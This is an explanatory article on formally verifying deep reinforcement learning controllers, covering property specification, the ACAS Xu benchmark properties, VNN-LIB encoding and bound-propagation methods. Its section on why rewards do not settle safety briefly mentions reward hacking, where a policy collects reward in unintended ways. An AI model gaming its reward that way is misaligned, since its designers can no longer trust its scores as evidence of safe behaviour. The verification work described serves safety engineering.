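# Verifying deep reinforcement learning controllers: checking several outputs at once and meeting certification standards

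## Learned controllers and what it means to certify one

A deep reinforcement learning controller is a neural network that has learned by trial and error to control a machine or computer system. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes growing interest in such controllers in fields where failures are dangerous, such as driving and energy systems. The networks often perform very well, but nobody can tell from reading the numbers that make up a trained network how it will behave in a situation that never came up in training. Verification is the attempt to prove that a network meets a precise requirement on every input in a stated set. Where a fault could kill people, as in aviation, the manufacturer also needs approval from a public authority. Engineers use "certify" for both the proof and the approval, although the two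 apply to different things and rest on different evidence.

### State, action, reward and policy

The cart-pole problem is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. *Cart Pole*, a page in the documentation of the widely used Gymnasium software library, describes a cart on a frictionless track with a pole attached upright by a free joint. The controller must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right.

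The *state* describes the system at one moment, here with four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An *action* is a push to the left or right. After each push, the cart and pole move to a new state and the controller receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. In cart-pole the reward is 1 for every step. According to Gymnasium, an *episode*, or one run from start to finish, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track, or 500 steps have passed. The highest possible total reward is therefore 500.

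A *Markov decision process* describes this set-up mathematically. Marzari and colleagues write it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The cart's state therefore includes velocities, because position and angle alone would not determine where the pole goes next. Textbook definitions often take S to be finite, but the cart can be at any point on the track. Bacci's *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) allows for this by letting a state be any vector of n real numbers. Infinite state sets cause much of the difficulty of verification, since nobody can check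 the states one at a time.

The learner tries to maximize the *return*, the discounted sum of rewards R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ makes near rewards count more than distant ones and keeps an endless sum finite. With γ = 0.99, a pole that never falls gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An action can affect rewards long after it is taken. For example, a run of pushes that keeps the pole up now may carry the cart off the end of the track a hundred steps later.

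A *policy* is the function from observed state to action that the learning produces. In deep reinforcement learning, it is a neural network made of successive layers. In the common design that Bacci analyses, each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector, and replaces negative results with zero: zᵢ = max(0, Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The weights change during training but stay fixed afterwards, so the trained policy is an ordinary function that is complicated but can be analysed. A policy in use is called a *controller*, the system it steers is the *plant*, and the two together form a *closed loop*.

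### What comes out of the network

Policies differ in what their output numbers mean, and the difference determines what a requirement can refer to.

Some networks put out one score per action, and the controller takes the action with the best score. Q-learning, one of the oldest training methods, works this way. It estimates for each state and action a value Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking that action and acting well afterwards. A cart-pole network of this type has two outputs, and the cart goes in the direction of the larger. Only the order of the scores matters: outputs of 3.1 and 3.0 produce the same push as outputs of 90 and 10. (The convention can run the other way. In the networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, the lowest score wins.)

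Other networks output the command itself as a vector of continuous numbers, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting. The magnitudes of these numbers directly affect the plant, so a requirement has to limit the values, individually or in combination.

In a third design, common with policy gradient methods, the outputs describe a probability distribution from which the controller draws its action. A cart-pole network might put out 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right. For continuous commands, the outputs are usually the mean and spread of a bell curve. Bacci justifies acting at random when an adversary could exploit predictable behaviour or when the controller sees only part of the state. A bell curve gives every range of commands a nonzero probability, so a policy that samples from it cannot meet a requirement never to brake hard unless something clips the command. The engineer can instead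 limit the probability of a bad action, or verify the deterministic version that always takes the most probable action, provided that this version is the one put into service.

### Why good scores do not settle safety

Developers traditionally judge a policy by its average reward, which does not show whether the policy is safe. Gymnasium lists a reward threshold of 475 for cart-pole, and a policy that balances for all 500 steps in 95 episodes out of 100 but drops the pole in the other five still clears it. Test results also depend on the starting states the designers chose. Every cart-pole episode starts with all four state variables within 0.05 of zero, which puts the pole within three degrees of vertical, so a tester may learn little about recovery from a lean of ten degrees. Longer testing reduces the uncertainty but cannot eliminate it. In a passage that Urban (2025) reproduces in *Abstract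 Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, the developers of Reluplex, an early verification tool, note that earlier certification work on ACAS Xu had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but that these could not prove the absence of faulty behaviour in a network with continuous inputs. The reward may also fail to capture what the designer wanted. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) points to reward hacking, where a policy collects reward in a way that nobody intended.

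### From classifiers to controllers

Much of the work on verifying neural networks developed around image classifiers. It asks whether a network that labels an image x correctly will give the same label to every image made by changing each pixel of x by at most a small amount ε. Urban writes this set of nearby inputs as all x′ with maxᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε, and calls the network *locally robust* at x if C(x′) = C(x) for all of them, where C is the label the network assigns. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the field's annual contest that uses small photographs of 3,072 numbers each and sets ε to 1/255, a single step on the usual scale of pixel brightness.

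Part of this carries over to control. Marzari and colleagues observe that robustness and safety can coincide for a single decision. If the action at some state is safe, a tool built for classifiers can check that no small error in the sensor readings changes it to an unsafe one, without any information about the plant. Beyond that case the analogy weakens, for four reasons.

In reinforcement learning, nobody labels the correct action for each state as people label photographs for an image classifier, so whoever verifies a controller must first specify what counts as wrong. Requiring the action to stay the same under small input changes cannot replace that specification. A sound cart-pole policy has to switch from pushing left to pushing right somewhere, and a robustness check would report a failure in any neighbourhood that straddles the switch, even though nothing is wrong. A policy that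 always pushes left would pass every robustness check but drop the pole.

The input regions are also large and have physical units. For example, a typical requirement might cover every state in which the pole leans between two and eight degrees and the cart is within one unit of the centre. Ladner and colleagues include a set of control problems, called cersyve, in which the requirement must hold across the entire bounded state space. Those states have only two to six dimensions, far fewer than a photograph, but the network's behaviour can vary greatly across such a large region.

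A safety requirement may depend on several outputs at once. For a classifier, the correct label's score must exceed every other score, and a verifier can check the other scores one at a time. Marzari and colleagues give a navigation example where checking one pair at a time is not enough. A robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and its network scores three actions: forward (y₀), left (y₁) and right (y₂). Safety requires that forward never scores highest, so max(y₁, y₂) > y₀ for every sensor reading in the region. Left may score highest for some readings and right for others, so the requirement can be true even though "left always outscores forward" and "right always outscores forward" are both false. Continuous commands raise a similar difficulty, since a steering angle and a speed can each be within limits but together tip the vehicle over.

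Finally, each of a controller's actions alters its next input, as when a push moves the cart, whereas a classifier's output for one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy that is locally robust at every time step can still end in an unsafe state, because small errors compound over a long run. Researchers therefore distinguish open-loop verification, which concerns only the network's outputs, from closed-loop verification, which follows the network and the plant together through time. Closed-loop verification needs a model of the plant, and its conclusions hold only to the extent that the model is accurate.

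### Proved, violated, undecided

Since a region contains infinitely many inputs, no computer can run the network on each of them. *Abstract interpretation* instead computes with sets that are guaranteed to contain all possible values. Urban illustrates this with a shopping bill. Four items cost €9.95, €35.85, €24.95 and €4.85, which makes €75.60. Rounded up to €10, €40, €25 and €5, they make €80. A shopper with €80 knows from the rounded sum that she has enough. A shopper with €78 also has enough, but cannot tell from the rounded sum. A computed set of network outputs is likewise an *over-approximation*, meaning that it contains every value the network can produce on the region, and possibly some that it cannot.

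Verification has three possible verdicts. A property is *proved* if the verifier shows that it holds for every input in the region, and *violated* if the verifier finds a counterexample, an input on which the property fails. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network. Otherwise the property is *undecided*. This commonly happens when the over-approximation overlaps the forbidden outputs, but the network might never produce any of the values in the overlap. Many papers instead report "SAT" and "UNSAT", whose meaning depends on whether the formula given to the solver describes safe or unsafe behaviour. In the competition, the formula describes a counterexample, so "UNSAT" means proved.

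A method is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. Over-approximation is sound because if the oversized set avoids the forbidden outputs, the true set does too. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, works from sampled outputs instead, so it can report that a property holds when the samples missed a failure. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

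A method is *complete* if, given enough time, it always decides the problem. In the worst case, that time grows exponentially with the size of the network. The competition gives a rough idea of how much the extra computation helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, searches for a counterexample, computes bounds on the outputs and stops if neither settles the problem. It decided 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, keeps splitting undecided problems into smaller ones. It decided 3,164, leaving about 200 open.

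A verification algorithm that is sound on paper can still give wrong results when implemented in software. The competition organisers award 10 points for a correct verdict, nothing for an undecided one, and minus 150 for a wrong one. The large penalty is fair, since a false proof is much worse than no proof. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many of the algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but real processors round numbers.

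### Two meanings of "certify"

In the research literature, certifying a network usually means proving something about it. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and whose labels a verifier has also proved stable. One network in the competition labels 83.54% of its test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, a figure produced without the involvement of any authority.

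*Regulatory certification* is an authority's approval of a product. The same competition report also uses "certification" in this sense. Collins Aerospace contributed a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft components. Its stated motive is that safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance design and verification methods to gain approval from certification authorities. The authority approves equipment for an aircraft, with its sensors, processors and intended use, so a proof about one component can be at most part of the case for approval.

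Not all of the evidence has to be proof. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, call estimating the probability of failure an important step in certifying safety-critical systems, and their method estimates it by searching for failures without looking inside the system. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, argue that formal verification may be impossible for sufficiently complex systems, which leaves simulation as the main way to check them before deployment. This objection is serious for a whole self-driving car but weaker for a network with five inputs and a few hundred neurons.

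A correct proof can also establish little about whether a controller is safe. Suppose a verifier proves that the cart-pole network pushes right whenever the pole leans more than eight degrees to the right. The network now has a certificate in the mathematical sense, but a certification authority would also want to know whether pushing right at that point is enough to keep the pole from falling, whether the sensor reports the angle correctly, and whether the processor on the cart computes the same numbers as the model used in the proof.

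## Writing down the property to check

A verifier needs the requirement as a formula. For a single decision, the formula consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The network f satisfies the property if f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) calls X the pre-condition and Y the post-condition. Choosing them takes engineering judgement, and a verifier does not detect a bad choice.

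### Requirements on a single decision

The simplest property confines one output to a range: a ≤ y₀ ≤ b for every x in X. Demarchi and colleagues give the example of a cruise controller that reads the car's speed (0 to 50), the relative speed of the car in front (−50 to 50) and the distance between them (0 to 150), and outputs an acceleration. The property is −3 ≤ y₀ ≤ 1, which are the limits of the production controller that the network imitates. However, their paper's explanation of the formula gives the range as −1 to 3. A verifier using that range would fail a network for braking at −2, which is within the production controller's limits. Both versions are well-formed, so no tool can catch the error.

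Other properties concern which action the controller chooses. If it chooses the action with the highest score, "always choose action j" is a conjunction of inequalities, yⱼ > yᵢ for every other action i. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) gives the example of a drone with distance readings in four directions. If the reading on the right is at most 0.07 metres and the other three are larger, the score for turning left must exceed the score for turning right. The threshold of 0.07 metres is the smallest distance from which the drone can still turn away at top speed.

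"Never choose action j" is a disjunction (y₁ > yⱼ or y₂ > yⱼ, and so on for every output other than yⱼ), which is equivalent to maxᵢ≠ⱼ yᵢ > yⱼ. Corsi and colleagues apply this to a robot arm whose network has twelve outputs, two for each joint. When a joint has reached its left limit, the score for rotating it further left must be lower than at least one of the other eleven. Which output is higher may differ from one input to the next, as with the robot facing an obstacle, so "right always outscores left" is a stronger property than "never choose left".

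"Always j" and "never j" are both special cases of requiring the highest-scoring action to come from a permitted set A, which means that the best score inside A must exceed the best score outside it. For "always j", A contains only j, and for "never j", it contains every other action. A verifier refutes "always j" by finding an input on which at least one other action scores as high as j or higher, and refutes "never j" by finding an input on which j scores at least as high as every other action. Counting ties as failures is the cautious choice, because the action taken on a tie depends on the surrounding code.

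Continuous commands often need a joint limit. A car that takes a bend of curvature κ (one divided by the radius) at speed v has a sideways acceleration of v²κ. If a network outputs both v and κ, the property might be v²κ ≤ 4, in metres per second squared. This formula is nonlinear, and Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) noted in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* that almost all available verifiers handled only linear or piecewise-linear constraints. One solution is to verify a stricter linear condition, such as v/30 + κ/0.03 ≤ 1, which guarantees that v²κ ≤ 4 for non-negative v and κ. Outputs that violate the linear condition may still satisfy the original limit. For example, a car travelling at 2 metres per second round a bend of ten metres' radius breaks the linear condition, although its sideways acceleration is only 0.4 metres per second squared.

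Robustness to sensor noise is the same property as local robustness for image classifiers, except that each sensor has its own tolerance, |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δᵢ, because a controller's inputs have different units. For continuous commands, the output must change by at most some ε. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points, using a single δ for all inputs. At one point, they found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 and proved robustness for δ = 0.025. At another, they proved robustness for δ = 0.1, but the proof took about four hours, compared with six seconds for δ = 0.01.

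### Relations between two runs

Some requirements compare the network's outputs on two different inputs. Cart-pole is symmetrical, so a network that pushes left in state x should push right in the mirror-image state −x. Monotonicity is another such requirement. A cruise controller should accelerate at least as much in state x′ as in state x, or f(x′) ≥ f(x), if the only difference is that x′ has a larger gap to the car in front. These properties are attractive because they don't require specifying the correct action in any state. They are weak on their own, though, since a cart-pole network that always pushes towards the wrong side also satisfies the symmetry requirement.

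Global robustness requires that any two inputs within δ of each other give outputs within ε of each other, without reference to a nominal reading. This suits continuous commands. For discrete actions, the requirement can apply to the action scores but not to the chosen action, which has to change somewhere in the input space.

A verifier checks such a relation by placing two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of neurons. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks. Properties that relate several runs are called hypersafety properties. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a tutorial held at Airbus, covers how to analyze them by abstract interpretation.

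### Requirements over time

The remaining properties concern the closed loop. Let sₜ be the state at step t and X₀ the set of permitted starting states.

A controller avoids bad states if sₜ stays outside a set B for every starting state in X₀ and every t. For cart-pole, B contains the states whose pole angle or cart position ends an episode. A controller reaches a goal if, for every starting state in X₀, sₜ is in a set G at some t ≤ T. If a robot must reach its charging dock within 200 steps, G contains the states where it is at the dock, and T is 200.

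Stability means that the state stays within any chosen distance of an equilibrium s*, such as the pole standing upright and still, provided that it starts close enough. A stronger form also requires the state to converge to s*. A cart-pole controller that can only push left or right with a fixed force cannot satisfy the stronger form because it never comes to rest. A realistic substitute is to require that the state enter a small region around s* and stay there.

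When the plant behaves randomly, for example because of wind, a guarantee for every trajectory may be impossible. The property then becomes a bound on the probability of failure: P(sₜ is in B for some t ≤ T) ≤ p. The bound needs both T and p, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure over one minute of operation is a much higher failure rate than the same chance over one year.

Computer scientists call the first kind of property *safety* (nothing bad happens) and the second *liveness* (something good eventually happens). Without a deadline, liveness is hard to refute, because the good event might always come one step later. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore look for a run that returns to an earlier state without having passed through a good one, because such a loop can repeat for ever. If the state includes a countdown, it can never repeat, so they use *bounded liveness* instead. A run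 of k steps violates this property if no state from some chosen step onwards is good.

### ACAS Xu and its ten properties

ACAS Xu is the standard test case for properties that compare outputs. It advises an unmanned aircraft, the *ownship*, on how to avoid another aircraft, the *intruder*. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) lists seven state variables: the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ to it, its relative heading ψ, the two speeds, the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second).

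Julian and colleagues trained the ACAS Xu networks by supervised regression, not reinforcement learning, to reproduce a table of scores for each advisory. Engineers had computed the table by modeling encounters as a Markov decision process and using dynamic programming, which calculates the scores from a known model instead of estimating them by trial and error. The table took hundreds of gigabytes. A thinned-out version still held 600 million numbers and needed more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics. The networks cut the storage by a factor of 1,000, and their training included extra penalties for errors likely to change the best advisory. Their outputs have the same form as those of a Q-learning policy, so ACAS Xu is a fair test of a verifier. However, properties are easier to write for ACAS Xu because the network can be compared with the table, while a policy trained by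 reinforcement learning usually has no such reference.

Katz and colleagues verified 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. The lowest score determines the advisory in these networks, but the highest does in the paper by Julian and colleagues, so anyone who reuses a property needs to check the direction of every inequality. The table lists the ten properties and their 2017 results.

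| No. | Situation | Requirement | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for clear of conflict at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 undecided |
| 2 | Same as 1 | Clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, approaching | Never clear of conflict | 42 | All proved |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship | Never clear of conflict | 42 | All proved |
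| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Always strong right | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder far away | Always clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Always strong left | 1 | Proved |
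| 10 | Intruder far away | Always clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |

The developers drew opposite conclusions from the two violated properties. For property 8, the counterexample was an input on which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they decided that the networks were right and the property was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can have the worst score even when the intruder is far away.

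Later tools settled more cases. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) reports a counterexample to property 7. It also tests properties 3 and 4 on all 45 networks and finds that three fail both. Since Katz and colleagues had proved both properties for 42 networks, these three must be the ones they left out. Those networks are used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for at least 60 seconds, so giving no alert may well be correct.

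### Encoding a property in VNN-LIB

Verification tools share two file formats. ONNX, a general exchange format for neural networks, stores the network, and VNN-LIB stores the property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists both as the competition's standard formats. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the current version of VNN-LIB in December 2025.

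A VNN-LIB file describes a failure, and the verifier searches for an input that produces it. The encoding of property 2 therefore describes a distant, slow intruder for which "clear of conflict" has the highest score. After a first line stating the version of the format, the file reads:

```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input  X real [1,5])
  (declare-output Y real [1,5]))

; the input region, in rescaled units
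(assert (and (>= X[0,0]  0.6)  (<= X[0,0]  0.6798577687)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] -0.5)  (<= X[0,1]  0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,2] -0.5)  (<= X[0,2]  0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,3]  0.45) (<= X[0,3]  0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,4] -0.5)  (<= X[0,4] -0.45)))

; the failure: clear of conflict has the highest score
(assert (and (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]) (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,2])
             (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,3]) (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,4])))
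```

The inputs are ρ, θ, ψ, the ownship's speed and the intruder's speed. The outputs follow the order in *SpecRepair* (2021): clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right. Katz and colleagues state the region as ρ ≥ 55,947.691 feet, ownship speed ≥ 1,145 feet per second and intruder speed ≤ 60 feet per second. The networks take rescaled inputs, so a file with these original values would be valid but would describe the wrong inputs. The rescaled numbers above come from Alberti (2021), in *Add ACAS XU property #1 in why3 syntax*, a software patch for property 1, which has the same input region.

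If no input satisfies all the assertions, the property is proved. "Never the worst" is a disjunction, so its failure is a conjunction of four comparisons. Property 5, "always strong right", is a conjunction, so its failure is a disjunction. It begins `(or (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,4]) (<= Y[0,1] Y[0,4])` and continues with the same comparison for the other two outputs.

The person writing the file has to do this negation by hand, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that users struggle to check the result. Even specialists make mistakes with it. Marzari and colleagues define Y as the set of unsafe outputs, but for the robot facing an obstacle, they give Y as max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, which is the safe condition. A verifier given that formula would report every safe decision as a violation. A simple precaution is to run the network on a few inputs whose verdict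 is obvious and check that the formula gives the expected verdict.

According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the first version of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, so tools implemented incompatible variants. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output. To check a relation between two runs, users had to merge two copies of the network into a new file, which was no longer the file the machine used. Version 2.0 can declare a second network as equal to the first. It also makes the arithmetic explicit. The word `real` in the example lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but the resulting proof may not hold for a processor's rounded arithmetic.

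### What failed in three learned systems

Eliyahu and colleagues wrote properties for three controllers trained with reinforcement learning. Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the Internet, Pensieve picks the resolution of the next few seconds of a video, and DeepRM assigns jobs to a computing cluster. Their tool, whiRL, searches for runs of up to k steps that violate a property.

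| System | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In excellent network conditions, eventually change the sending rate | No violation up to k = 10 |
| Aurora | In excellent network conditions, eventually raise the rate | Violated at k = 2 |
| Aurora | Under high packet loss, lower the rate at once | Violated at k = 1 |
| Aurora | Under persistent high packet loss, eventually lower the rate | No violation up to k = 8, then undecided |
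| Pensieve | If downloads are fast, do not keep choosing the lowest resolution | Violated for every k from 2 to 8 |
| Pensieve | If downloads are slow and the buffer is nearly empty, do not keep choosing higher resolutions | No violation for k from 2 to 8 |
| DeepRM | With half the resources free and five small jobs waiting, schedule one | Listed as proved, but see below |
| DeepRM | With all resources free and one large job waiting, schedule it | Listed as violated, but see below |
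| DeepRM | With no resources free and five small jobs waiting, wait | Violated at k = 1 |
| DeepRM | With no resources free and five large jobs waiting, wait | Violated at k = 1 |

Six of the ten properties failed. For DeepRM, it is unclear which of the two properties holds, because the paper names the first as the proved one but describes it in the wording of the second.

The Aurora results show that a property's wording can decide whether a controller passes. The first property fails only if the network's output stays at exactly zero, so a controller that keeps slowing down on a perfect connection passes. In the counterexample to the second property, the network does this, cutting the rate repeatedly until it reaches the minimum, where it stays. The two properties about packet loss cover the same conditions, but the one that requires an immediate rate reduction fails, while the one that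 requires an eventual reduction holds in every run the tool could check.

Eliyahu and colleagues verified modified versions of the published systems. They replaced Aurora's activation functions with ones their verifier could handle and retrained it, and they made Pensieve and DeepRM deterministic. They also note that some of the systems include manual rules that override the network. A scheduler that tries to start a job on a full cluster may therefore do no harm in practice, but the engineer then has to include the override in the model or verify it separately.

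### Where properties come from and what they miss

Some properties come from physical limits or from an older system, as with the arm's joint limits and the cruise controller's range. Others state what a specialist considers obvious, and often contain invented numbers. To express "excellent network conditions", Eliyahu and colleagues required the ratio of current to minimum delay to lie between 1.00 and 1.01, so a proof for that range does not cover a ratio of 1.02. They call such choices fairly ad hoc.

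Researchers can also extract properties from the network itself. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes searching one ACAS Xu network for input regions in which every input leads to the same advisory, and proving 3,600 such properties in about a minute each on average. Domain experts then validated some properties that were new to them. Their review is essential because an extracted property describes what the network does, including its mistakes.

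Even a respected set of properties can leave most of a controller's behaviour unexamined. Properties 5 to 10 of ACAS Xu apply to only five of the 45 networks, so the other 40 are checked against at most the first four. The properties can also cover very small regions of the input space. Property 3 covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, angles within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and nearly opposite headings at high speed. This is about one part in 40 million of the input space, taking the ranges in property 7 as the whole space. In this region the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting. The proof shows that the network gives an alert there, but by then a turn of 3 degrees per second achieves almost nothing.

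Good individual decisions also don't guarantee a safe flight. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks in closed loop and found that they can fail to prevent a collision. Corsi and colleagues found that a model satisfying all the standard properties in their list still had collisions. They recommend broad rules such as "if there is an intruder close on the left, never turn left". Such rules cover far more situations, but a trained network rarely satisfies them everywhere.

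A broad region that gives each input an independent range usually includes states that cannot occur. For example, Pensieve's inputs include the download time and throughput for each recent piece of video. Given the size of the piece, either number determines the other, but independent ranges allow a short download time with a low throughput. The exact relation involves a product of the two, which few verifiers support, so Eliyahu and colleagues fixed one of them in each query.

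A property proved over a region that includes impossible states still holds for the states that can occur. However, including impossible states makes the property harder to prove and can produce counterexamples that would never arise in use. An engineer should therefore check whether a counterexample is physically possible before retraining the network. The engineer should be just as careful about excluding states from the region, because a broken or miscalibrated sensor can feed the network a combination of readings that no real situation would produce, and the controller will still act on it.

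## Bounding what the network can output

Once the property is written as a formula, a verifier has to determine which outputs the network can produce on the input region X. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so most verifiers compute an over-approximation and check whether it lies entirely within the acceptable outputs Y. For this kind of analysis, Marzari and colleagues define a violation as a computed set that lies entirely among the unsafe outputs, which happens only if the network fails on every input in X. Failing on a single input also violates the property, so tools search for counterexamples separately by running the network on chosen inputs.

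Two papers started the main lines of work. *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses a solver to search for a counterexample, and proves a property by showing that none exists. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) instead passes a set of inputs through the network layer by layer. It adapts abstract interpretation, which computer scientists had long used to analyse ordinary programs. AI2 leaves some true properties undecided, but it was much faster than the solvers of its time and could handle convolutional image networks that they could not. Today's leading tools combine the two approaches.

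### Intervals

A network with two inputs is enough to show how the methods differ. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1.

```
z1 = x1 + x2        h1 = max(0, z1)
z2 = x1 - x2        h2 = max(0, z2)
L  = h1 + h2 + 0.5
R  = h1
```

L and R could be the scores for steering left and right. The question here is how large L can get.

The simplest method gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit. Suppose each input xᵢ of a layer lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ], and the layer computes z = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ. Then z is largest when xᵢ = uᵢ wherever the weight wᵢ is positive and xᵢ = lᵢ wherever it is negative, and smallest when these choices are reversed. The activation function max(0, z), called a *ReLU*, turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

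In the example, z₁ lies in [0, 2] and z₂ in [−1, 1], so h₁ lies in [0, 2], h₂ in [0, 1] and L in [0.5, 3.5]. The true maximum of L is only 2.5. Interval arithmetic overestimates it by adding the maxima of h₁ and h₂, although no single input produces both. Both inputs must be 1 for h₁ to reach 2, which makes h₂ 0, while h₂ reaches 1 only if x₂ is 0, which makes h₁ 1.

This error builds up from layer to layer. Urban works through a network with two inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs. Intervals give output ranges of [0, 10] and [−4, 4], which overlap, so they do not show which output is larger. The exact ranges are [2, 8] and [−1, 1], so the first output is always larger. Every hidden neuron stays positive on the whole input region, so the network is linear there and the entire error comes from treating related quantities as independent.

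### Zonotopes

A *zonotope* keeps track of those relations. It writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms ε₁, ε₂, …, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1:

x = c + g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + …

The range of x is its centre c plus or minus the sum of |gᵢ|, where the gᵢ are the coefficients of the noise terms. A linear layer can be applied exactly by multiplying the centre and coefficients by the weights and adding the bias b to the centre. Noise terms that two quantities share can then cancel, which is not possible with intervals.

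A ReLU causes no loss if its input keeps the same sign throughout the region. If l ≥ 0, the output equals the input, and if u ≤ 0, the output is zero. Such a neuron is called *stable*. An *unstable* neuron, with l < 0 < u, has a kink inside its range, and the zonotope has to cover it with a sloping band:

h = λz + μ + με_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λl/2.

The new noise term ε_new stands for the uncertainty about where in the band the true value lies.

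In the example, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂. This gives z₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, which is never negative, so h₁ = z₁. The other neuron is unstable, since z₂ = 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ ranges from −1 to 1. With λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, the formula gives h₂ = 0.25 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃. Adding everything up,

L = 1.75 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃,

which lies in [0.5, 3.0]. The coefficient of ε₂ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, because raising x₂ increases h₁ but decreases h₂.

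Zonotopes can give looser limits than the interval method. The zonotope band for h₂ extends down to −0.5, while the interval method gives a lower limit of 0, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. A verifier can compute both limits and keep the tighter one. Each unstable neuron also adds a noise term to the zonotope, so the description of the set grows as it passes through a large network.

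### Linear upper and lower bounds

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), two closely related methods, place each neuron between two straight lines. Stable neurons again need no approximation. For an unstable one,

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For the lower line, DeepPoly uses α = 1 if u is greater than −l and α = 0 otherwise, as Urban explains. A later refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts α for each neuron by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as possible.

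To find an upper bound on an output, the verifier starts from the output's formula and works backwards. It replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient by its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient by its lower line. It repeats this for each earlier layer until only the inputs remain, then inserts the input limits. For L, the upper line of the unstable neuron is h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 0.5, so

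L ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3.0.

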